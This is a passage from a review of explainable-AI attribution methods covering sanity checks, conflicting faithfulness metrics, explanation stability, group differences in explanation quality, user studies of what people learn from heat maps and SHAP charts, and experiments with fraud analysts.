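In another check, researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, or add noise to them, and compute the heat map again. If the map looks the same, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Poolpol and colleagues credit these sanity checks to Adebayo and others, who showed that some saliency methods can be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels it learned from. Researchers still use the check, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* applies a version that injects noise into the network's layers.

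This check is a minimal requirement. If Dana's bank scrambled the coefficients in its formula, the bars in her chart should change. A chart that showed only how far she was from the average on each feature would stay the same and fail the check. But a chart that attached the right bars to the wrong features would pass, because its bars would still change with the coefficients.

### Salience or usefulness?

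Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran what amounts to a more realistic sanity check. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave them different reasons to care about a translucent watermark:

| Training images | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | What the watermark indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | Probably a dog |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
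| No watermark | 0% | 0% | Nothing, and the network has never seen it |

The networks trained on confounded images learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image, was 0.92 on similarly confounded test images but fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative.

If attributions reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more for networks trained on confounded images than for the others. Clark and colleagues explained the same test images with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods, and compared the average importance of the watermarked area with that of the whole image. Adding the watermark roughly doubled the area's relative importance, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation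 in this measure, depending on the method, while whether the training images had been confounded or balanced accounted for only 2% or 3%. An edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, produced a similar pattern.

They then stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The new networks were about as accurate as before, but several methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. For Integrated Gradients, the likely reason is that a baseline of zero favors pixels stored as high numbers, which is also why black pixels get no importance when they are stored as zero. A second experiment, with brightened and darkened pictures of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for four of the five methods.

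This is a serious problem for developers who use heat maps to look for shortcuts. In a well-known case from 2019, a heat map led researchers to discover that a classifier of horses and cars was relying on a photographer's watermark. The results of Clark and colleagues suggest that the map might have looked similar even if the classifier had not relied on the watermark. To find out whether it did, a developer would have to remove the watermark and see whether the predictions change.

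The experiment is weaker evidence that the scores misrepresent the networks, because a network can respond to a feature that is useless for the task. As Clark and colleagues recognise, the networks with balanced training may have detected the watermark to subtract it from the picture behind it. Watermarks also affected the networks that had never seen one, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark. So a high score for the watermark could be faithful in both cases. The reversal under the new colour coding is harder to defend as faithful. These results come from one common type of network with the methods at their default settings, so other networks might behave differently.

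Deletion tests, which remove a feature and measure how much the model's output changes, can give a high score to an explanation that highlights an uninformative feature. Suppose that one sensor records a patient's temperature plus an error caused by the heat of the room, a second records only that error, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading contains no information about the patient, but deleting it changes the output, so an explanation that ranks it highly scores well. Benchmarks in which the important features are known in advance can also mislead. If researchers paste conspicuous artificial lesions into scans, a method that only highlights conspicuous things will look accurate.

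### When the tests disagree

Two reasonable measures can prefer opposite explanations of one prediction. Suppose a model reads the complaint "terrible, awful, late" and gives a 90% probability that the customer is angry. Either "terrible" or "awful" is worth 50 percentage points, but having both adds nothing, and "late" is worth 40. One explanation highlights "terrible" and another highlights "late":

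| Highlighted word | Probability with only that word | Loss | Probability without that word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 50% | **40** | 90% | 0 |
| late | 40% | 50 | 50% | **40** |

Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops when only the highlighted words are kept. A smaller drop is better, and highlighting "terrible" scores better than highlighting "late". Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the highlighted words are removed. Here a larger drop is better, so "late" scores better.

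A third measure, infidelity, changes the input many times, multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature, and checks whether the total matches the change in the output. For the product of two numbers, 2 and 3, the gradient is (3, 2), which predicts the effect of tiny changes almost perfectly. But if both numbers drop to zero, the gradient predicts a fall of 12 instead of 6, while scores of (1.5, 1) predict the fall exactly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation means, which input changes are relevant to that meaning, and how to combine the results.

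In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) looked for such conflicts by using three measures to rank explanations of models for five tabular datasets. They found little consensus among the measures. One measure is how much the prediction changes when the top k features are altered. When they applied it to a spam-detection network, the best of several baselines for Integrated Gradients changed twice as k increased, and with one type of alteration, random scores beat one of the real explanations.

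They also tested the measures themselves by starting with correct explanations and shuffling a growing share of them among the cases, which should make the faithfulness score fall steadily. It did so for only one of the three measures, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) had proposed a similar check for text models, called diagnosticity, which is the probability that a measure scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. In practice, the less faithful explanation is usually random, so this test is also easy to pass.

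Recent evidence is more encouraging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 17 measures of explanation quality to 13 methods on models that read scanned documents. Several faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly, but the infidelity and monotonicity measures gave unreliable results. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. This ranking is limited evidence for occlusion, because many faithfulness tests remove features and measure the change in output, and occlusion computes its scores in much the same way. Measures that share this procedure can also agree with one another even when they are wrong.

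The agreement between two measures also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a new measure and finds that its correlation with infidelity is only 0.12 across all results, but 0.43 when comparing methods on the same dataset and model. The second figure is more relevant to someone choosing a method, because they would make the same kind of comparison.

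Sarpong and Commey advise evaluating a method with several different measures and reporting where they conflict. That is sensible for a researcher comparing methods in general, but a bank with a particular question can choose the measure that fits it. It can use sufficiency to check whether a few facts were enough for a decision, or comprehensiveness to check whether the decision depended on them. Neither measure shows whether a person will understand the explanation or decide better with it, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

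### Three kinds of stability

A stability test measures how much an explanation changes when someone reruns the method, alters the input slightly, or stores the same information in another form. Instability in these three cases has different causes and should be handled differently.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compares repeated runs of LIME and KernelSHAP on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, using 120 people from an American census dataset. The median rank correlation of the features between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of all the scores changed five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs.

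Some of that gap probably comes from how many samples each method used. LIME used 5,000 altered copies of each person, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 combinations of features, each averaged over 40 other people, for a total of 60,000 evaluations of the model. Random error typically falls with the square root of the sample size, so twelve times as many evaluations could alone cut it by a factor of about 3.5. Users who find LIME too variable can first try increasing the number of samples.

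The usual test of stability adds a little noise to every feature, computes a new explanation and adds up the differences between the old and new scores. If Dana's on-time payment rate rose from 82% to 83%, a stable explanation of her bank's formula would change that feature's score only from −14 to −13. Explanations of neural networks can be far less stable. Poolpol and colleagues cite studies in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its saliency map.

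**Changes in representation.** The census study was mainly about what happens when someone groups ages into ranges. Its author trained the model once and never changed it. In each test, the software replaced everyone's age with the middle of its range before the model received it. The ranges either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people:

| Age ranges | Predicted class changed | Median change in SHAP score for age | SHAP change ÷ run-to-run variation | LIME change ÷ run-to-run variation |
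|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Few predictions changed, but for between 45% and 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP score for age shifted by an amount larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs. The ranking of features hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.979 with the original ranking, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Someone who only checks which features rank highest would therefore miss the change in the age score, which is visible only in the size of its bar.

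These changes are large only relative to KernelSHAP's very small random variation between runs. The scores are in units of probability, so even the biggest median change, 59 times that variation, is about two percentage points. With ten ranges, the change is about a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers would care about.

LIME looks steadier in the last column partly because the variation between its runs is large enough to hide a modest effect. SHAP scores must also change when the prediction does, because they add up to it, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb the change in its intercept. The study couldn't separate these explanations, but it found that LIME's own measure of fit was no use as a warning, because its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout.

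### When is instability a fault?

When repeated runs give different explanations, the fault is always in the method or its settings, because neither the model nor the person has changed. Using more samples reduces this variation. If the top features still change after that, the honest course is to show the uncertainty or report a tie.

Whether an explanation should change when the input changes slightly depends on how the model behaves near that input. If a model's score drops steeply after the sixth past loan, two applicants with six and seven loans should get very different explanations even though they are nearly identical, and a method that smoothed over the difference would leave out something they need to know. With Dana's linear formula, the same change in explanation would be an error. A stability score alone can't distinguish these cases, so an analyst also has to check how the model's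 output changes around the input.

In the census study, grouping ages changed the information the model received. With three ranges of equal width, the model treated everyone under about 41 as 29. The study proves that, for KernelSHAP, this gives exactly the same scores as replacing the ages of the person being explained and the people used for comparison, then explaining the original model. A 20-year-old whom the model treats as 29 should therefore get a different score for age than if the model used 20. The score can be faithful to the model and still mislead a reader who thinks it describes the effect of being 20. A bank that groups ages before scoring applicants could avoid this by naming the range in the explanation.

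### Do some groups get worse explanations?

An explanation method could work well on average and still fail one group. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for men but not for women, doctors will learn to distrust the model's predictions only for men, and women will get more wrong diagnoses.

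To see whether quality differs in practice, they compared men and women in datasets of German loan applicants and of students, and racial groups among American criminal defendants. They applied six methods to a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset, and measured faithfulness in two ways, along with stability, consistency across repeated runs, and the number of features with sizeable scores. Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference between the groups:

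| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Overlap with a linear model's true top features | 2 of 18 |
| Change in prediction after disturbing the features ranked as unimportant | 11 of 36 |
| Number of features with sizeable scores | 11 of 36 |
| Stability under small changes | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency across repeated runs | 1 of 36 |

If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5% level. The tests aren't independent, because each compares five averages per group from random splits of the same dataset, and several of the methods give similar explanations. The 30 significant results therefore suggest that real differences exist but don't show how common they are. Integrated Gradients had the most, with 9 in 27 comparisons, and SHAP had 8. Dai and colleagues mention concurrent work that also found group differences in faithfulness.

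Some of these differences may come from the model. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group than for another, in which case longer explanations for that group are correct. The model can also affect the measure that disturbs unimportant features. In a logistic regression, the same small disturbance moves a prediction of 50% almost three times as far as a prediction of 10%. If one group's predictions are closer to 50%, its explanations will look less faithful even when the method has ranked every feature correctly.

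An auditor who finds a gap should therefore compare people with similar predictions before blaming the explanation method. The auditor should also check each measure, because half of the combinations of method, model and dataset with any significant gap showed it on only one measure. A bank's explanations could be equally stable for men and women but less faithful for one group.

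## What do people learn about a model from an attribution?

A reader may learn nothing about a model from an explanation, even one that is faithful and stable. Researchers measure what people learn by testing simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing explanations. Attributions have improved these predictions in some experiments with tables and photographs but made no measurable difference in others.

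### How researchers measure learning

Suppose Dana's bank wants to know whether its charts teach people how its model works. It shows one group sixteen applicants with the model's decisions and the charts, and shows another group the same applicants and decisions without the charts. Both groups then predict the model's decisions for new applicants, without charts. This is called a forward simulation test. In a counterfactual simulation test, people see an applicant, the model's decision and the chart, then predict what the model would decide if some of the applicant's details changed.

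The new applicants should be shown without charts because a chart can reveal the answer. Dana's bars add up to −27, so anyone who knows the average score and the pass mark can work out that the bank refused her, without understanding why a late payment matters. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted a model's output from the explanations alone. Success at that task may show only that the explanations contained the answer.

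The test should also include as many wrong predictions as right ones. Otherwise, if the model can usually tell a wolf from a husky, someone who can too will score well by guessing the correct label, even if they have learned nothing about how the model works.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing whether they can predict the model's output, but it measures how well they think they understood. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding and trust higher when a chart came with a language model's written explanation. Those ratings don't show whether anyone could predict the next output of the model the chart described, and a fluent but mistaken explanation might also have raised them.

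### Census records and film reviews

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave both kinds of simulation test to 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some students took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

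In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new cases. The measure was the change in accuracy between the two rounds. These are the results for LIME, with both kinds of test combined:

| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
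|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |

The gain on census records is large, but only a few students used LIME on each kind of data. Hase and Bansal also tested four other kinds of explanation, including rules, similar examples and a combination of all the methods. Of the 20 comparisons they report, two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one on average. The failures to find a gain are just as uncertain, because the interval for film reviews includes a gain of ten points.

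One example from the study shows how an attribution can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its rating after three words were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". The rating became negative. LIME had given each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so nothing in its explanation suggested that replacing them would matter. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

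Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. On census records, the combined explanation had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. For individual answers, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Ratings and accuracy could still be weakly related, but ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

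### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Seeing the same examples twice can improve performance. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by putting different people in each condition. They recruited 1,150 online workers. About 240 per dataset passed their checks, which left roughly 30 per condition. Participants saw five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times, with different images each time.

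One group saw no heat maps, six groups each saw maps from one attribution method, and a control group saw maps that highlighted conspicuous areas without using the network at all. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement:

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
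|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. This is some of the clearest evidence that attributions can teach people something true and important about a model. The leaf result is also encouraging, because non-experts had little chance of finding the network's strategy on their own.

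The husky experiment used only a network that had a shortcut. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments suggest that a heat map can highlight a conspicuous area whether or not the network relies on it. Participants might therefore also have inferred a shortcut from maps of a network that had none.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network is responding to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that attributions helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) went on to develop methods meant to identify both the visual concepts a network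 responds to and their location.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether faithfulness scores from a deletion test predicted which maps would be useful. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf images were among the most faithful by this measure. A developer therefore can't use a deletion score to choose the map people will learn most from. But this is no reason to prefer unfaithful maps, because there were only six methods per dataset and the scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

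### Further successes, and the average effect

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated a model's prediction for a new case before seeing the answer and, in some groups, an explanation. Those who received interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one, understood the model significantly better than those who received no explanations. Single-value counterfactuals brought no significant improvement.

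In *Transferable XAI* (2026), people who had seen explanations made more accurate estimates in a related prediction task. However, they were estimating the explainer's output, which can differ from the model's. People can learn an explanation well and still be wrong about the model if the explanation is unfaithful.

Many more experiments measure whether explanations help people do a job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers looking for defective products, and radiologists looking for lung lesions, did better with a score and a heat map than with the score alone. A heat map can help by directing attention to the right place, which is valuable even if nobody learns to predict the model.

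Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People performed better with AI and explanations than with no support, but in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the AI's prediction improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference, but we can't tell from this whether the choice between, say, LIME and SHAP matters.

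*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found some benefits but also many null results and some harm. The maps usually helped people understand the AI only on cases it had got wrong, and usually helped them judge the image only on cases it had got right. An experiment's average result can therefore depend heavily on how many of the AI's errors the researchers include.

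### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people read an attribution correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income. Five used SHAP charts and six used charts from a generalized additive model, which people can read directly.

Kaur and colleagues had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about this. One of the others, who was using the additive model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that the data contained three names for the same kind of employer. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems, but they rated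 their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, gave them a tutorial, and asked what the score axis on each chart meant. For the charts that explained a single prediction:

- 5.6% described the axis accurately
- 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description
- 23.4% only repeated its label
- 54.6% did not understand it, and often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes

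These figures combine results from both tools. SHAP users answered fewer questions about the charts correctly than users of the additive model and found the task more demanding. But the tools explained different models and drew different charts, so the gap can't be due to Shapley values alone. Writing a definition is also harder than using a chart, and some people who only repeated the label may have understood more than they wrote.

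About half the respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other respondents, but thought it about as ready for use and were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, model or tool. One person looking at a rearranged SHAP chart said its top features made "actual sense". Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

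### How people read the scores

*CoAX* looked more closely at the reasoning behind such answers. Its researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from five features. Some saw signed attributions, some saw only the scores that supported the decision, and some saw no explanation. The students used four main strategies:

- **Attend to a few features.** They decided which features usually mattered and ignored the others, along with any chart.
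- **Compare the features with the longest bars.** They recalled earlier cases with similar values for those features.
- **Sum the evidence.** They added up the influences for and against each decision, supplying the directions from memory if the chart didn't show them.
- **Match the pattern of bars.** They remembered which features had had long bars for each decision, and ignored the features' values.

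These strategies can lead to different predictions from the same chart. Suppose Dana's bank shows only the scores that support its decision, and readers have to guess whether it approved another invented applicant, Omar:

```
Feature                     Omar    Support for the decision
Credit used                  95%    ############  12
Months since late payment      3    ######         6
On-time payment rate         92%    ####           4
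Age                           44                   0
Number of past loans           6                   0
```

The readers have already seen that Dana was refused and Ben was approved. Ben had used only 5% of his credit and was average in every other way.

| Strategy | Reasoning | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to a few features | Payment rate is what matters, and 92% is much better than Dana's 82% | Approved |
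| Compare the features with the longest bars | Dana had also used most of her credit and paid late three months ago | Refused |
| Sum the evidence | Heavy credit use and a recent late payment both lower a score | Refused |
| Match the pattern of bars | Credit use has the longest bar, as it did for Ben | Approved |

The bank refused Omar. The three visible features lower his score by 22 and the other two raise it by 8, so he scores 44, compared with an average of 58. The last reader was mistaken because credit use can have a long bar for opposite reasons.

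Even summing signed bars can mislead. If Omar had used 50% of his credit, his bars would total −5 and most of their length would point towards refusal. But his score would be 53 and the bank would approve him, because the average applicant scores eight points above the pass mark.

To see how common the strategies are, *CoAX* tested 335 people online and identified the strategy that best fitted each person's answers. About 14% seemed to be guessing. When shown signed attributions, all the others fitted the summing strategy. When shown only supporting scores, 37% to 39% fitted summing, 22% to 35% attended to a few features, 18% to 37% compared the features with the longest bars, and 3% to 7% matched patterns of bars. These shares are estimates because the analysis could only choose among strategies that the researchers had programmed.

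Summing generally produced the most correct answers, which is unsurprising when the signed chart is visible, because its bars nearly show the decision. The tests without charts are better evidence of learning. In those tests, people who had trained with either kind of explanation did better than people who had never seen one. However, only 32% to 65% of people trained on signed attributions still gave answers that fit the summing strategy, and the rest went back to relying on a few features.

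This is a success for attributions, though two features of the design may have inflated it. People in the explanation groups answered each training case twice, before and after seeing the chart, which gave them more practice. The researchers also excluded 165 people, a third of those recruited, for failing questions about the task and charts, but a bank couldn't exclude applicants who misread its charts.

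### Does an important feature cause the outcome?

A model can predict salary partly from whether someone rents a penthouse, but moving into one won't raise anyone's salary. The feature is important to the prediction because salary affects housing.

A feature can even be important to a model without being related to the outcome. In the earlier example of two hospital sensors, the one that records only the error from room heat gets a Shapley score because the model uses it to correct the other sensor, even though room heat neither causes nor predicts the patient's temperature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses this pattern, in which the outcome and an unrelated feature both affect a third measurement, and proposes a version of the Shapley value that uses causal knowledge.

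The supposed causes can also differ from model to model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* compared the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across models with nearly identical accuracy. Each ranking might describe its own model correctly, but they can't all show how much the feature matters in the world. Sarpong and Commey note that some attributions have a causal meaning if the model fits the data well and the user already has the correct causal diagram, but most people who see a chart don't have one.

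People may draw causal conclusions from an attribution even when it doesn't support them. *EUCA* (2021) showed members of the public several kinds of explanation for predictions about house prices and health, and found that participants tended to assume the listed factors caused the outcome. One said of a feature attribution that "maybe there are other factors here that I can do something about". Only a few wanted stronger evidence before acting on an explanation. These are interview comments, so they don't show how much the explanations changed people's beliefs.

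Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, measured such a change, using counterfactuals instead of attributions. They asked 93 people for advice on raising a friend's salary. One group considered nine factors, such as an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system had used the factors to predict a salary below £30,000. A third group saw both the prediction and an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant.

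The third group was more willing than the others to recommend acting on the factors, although it didn't consider them significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did. The effect was fairly small. The researchers detected no effect for an advanced degree or sector of employment, which people already thought worth changing.

In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations don't show what causes a higher salary. The note lowered the explanation group's recommendations to about the same level as those of people who had seen only the prediction. A bank could add a similar sentence to its letters at almost no cost. Bar charts don't describe a change and its result, so they may mislead people less than counterfactuals do, but *EUCA*'s participants made the same kind of mistake with attributions.

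### When people see conflicting explanations

Few experiments have shown people conflicting explanations. In the pilot study in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), participants saw an explanation supporting a model's prediction and another, from a model that disagreed, opposing it. This reduced overreliance (following wrong predictions) without lowering participants' overall accuracy.

That result is promising for decisions, but conflicting explanations of a single model are a different problem. Readers have good reason to be careful when two models disagree, because at least one prediction is wrong. LIME and SHAP, however, explain the same prediction about Dana, so a conflict between them doesn't suggest that the prediction is wrong. The experienced users in Krishna and colleagues' study often settled such conflicts by a method's reputation or their own intuition, and someone without their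 training would have even less basis for choosing.

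## Does the choice of method change the decisions of fraud analysts?

A model scores each online order for its risk of fraud. Software approves the safest orders and declines the riskiest, and fraud analysts decide whether the rest go through. Researchers have compared explanation methods in studies with professional analysts, real orders and a model in everyday use. They have found that explanations affect analysts' confidence and sometimes their speed but not, so far, their accuracy.

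### Three explainers and three analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits every change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that step. Three analysts reviewed orders an online retailer received in November 2019, half of them fraudulent. They first saw only the order details, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in the same format for every method.

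| Information shown | Reviews | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

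Seeing the model's score made the analysts faster, but they were still barely more accurate than chance. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, which was not significant even at the lenient 10% level that Jesus and colleagues used. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explainers, but speed did, and analysts were fastest with TreeInterpreter.

The three methods gave the analysts quite different explanations. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%, or between one and two features. Across the experiment, LIME's explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of those appeared in 90% of them, while TreeInterpreter's used 107. The analysts were less likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster, perhaps because it kept showing them the same features.

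The study by Jesus and colleagues doesn't rule out an effect of the choice of explainer on accuracy. They chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points, and the explainers were at most 3.2 points apart. Small samples can also create apparent effects. The analysts agreed with one another on 85% of decisions with LIME and 64% with SHAP, but those percentages correspond to 33 and 25 out of 39 pairwise comparisons, which would come from only 13 shared orders for each method.

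### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), returned to the same retailer, model and analysts with new orders. They made several changes:

- 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue.
- Analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they could at work.
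- Each condition had 500 orders.
- Two placebo conditions showed randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.
- The main outcome was money lost.

The last change matters because accuracy weights every mistake equally. The researchers estimated that declining a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer about $80 in present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Their metric, percent dollar regret, is the total of these losses as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Accuracy is especially misleading when fraud is rare. Someone who approved every order in this experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition.

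| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
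| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy, mainly because analysts declined fewer legitimate orders. Declining a legitimate order costs less than approving a fraudulent one, so regret hardly changed. None of the explainers significantly improved on the score alone by any measure. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14, so TreeInterpreter no longer had its earlier speed advantage.

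Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion, but part of the contrast comes from their misreading of the 2021 study. They say that Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant increase in accuracy to explanations, but the study reported that the increase was not significant. Neither experiment established that explanations make analysts more accurate than the score alone does.

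The effect of the score did reverse, from a loss of 11 points to a gain of about 6. The lower fraud rate explains some of this, since applying the 2021 error rates to a queue with 15% fraud shrinks the loss to about 5 points. The option to escalate may have contributed, and so may chance, because the 2021 figure for the score alone comes from 200 reviews. If analysts did unusually badly on those reviews by chance, the explanations that followed would also have looked better than they were.

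The reported times also include 600 seconds that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for each escalated order. This accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score and about 6 of the 16 extra seconds with TreeSHAP. In both experiments, the analysts saw the order details first, then the score, then the explanations. Some of the score's benefit could therefore come from practice, though practice can't explain why the analysts slowed down again once they had explanations to read.

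Analysts could tell the real explanations from the placebos, which highlighted random or irrelevant features. They were "sure" of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and over ten percentage points more with real explanations, but the placebos did not raise that share. Yet dollar regret was similar in all these conditions. In interviews, the analysts asked for other kinds of help, such as information on how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, or a screen that used the explanation to make the relevant details more prominent.

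The experiment doesn't rule out that explanations help or harm analysts. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. The difference wasn't significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to reliably detect a drop of that size. Such a drop would matter because missed frauds are the expensive mistakes. Detection fell by a similar amount or more with placebo explanations, so if the drop is real, the cause may be the extra material on the screen or the order of the stages, rather than anything about LIME or SHAP.

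### Eight versions of the Shapley value

LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter differ in so many ways that even if one had clearly performed best, it would have been hard to tell why. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues varied only the rule for filling in missing features, which gave eight versions of the Shapley value. They trained neural networks to produce each version quickly and showed them all in the same interface, with the model's score, bars for the top four features, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high".

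The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews, some without an explanation. For each case they chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation:

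| Missing features replaced by | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Values from a uniform range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
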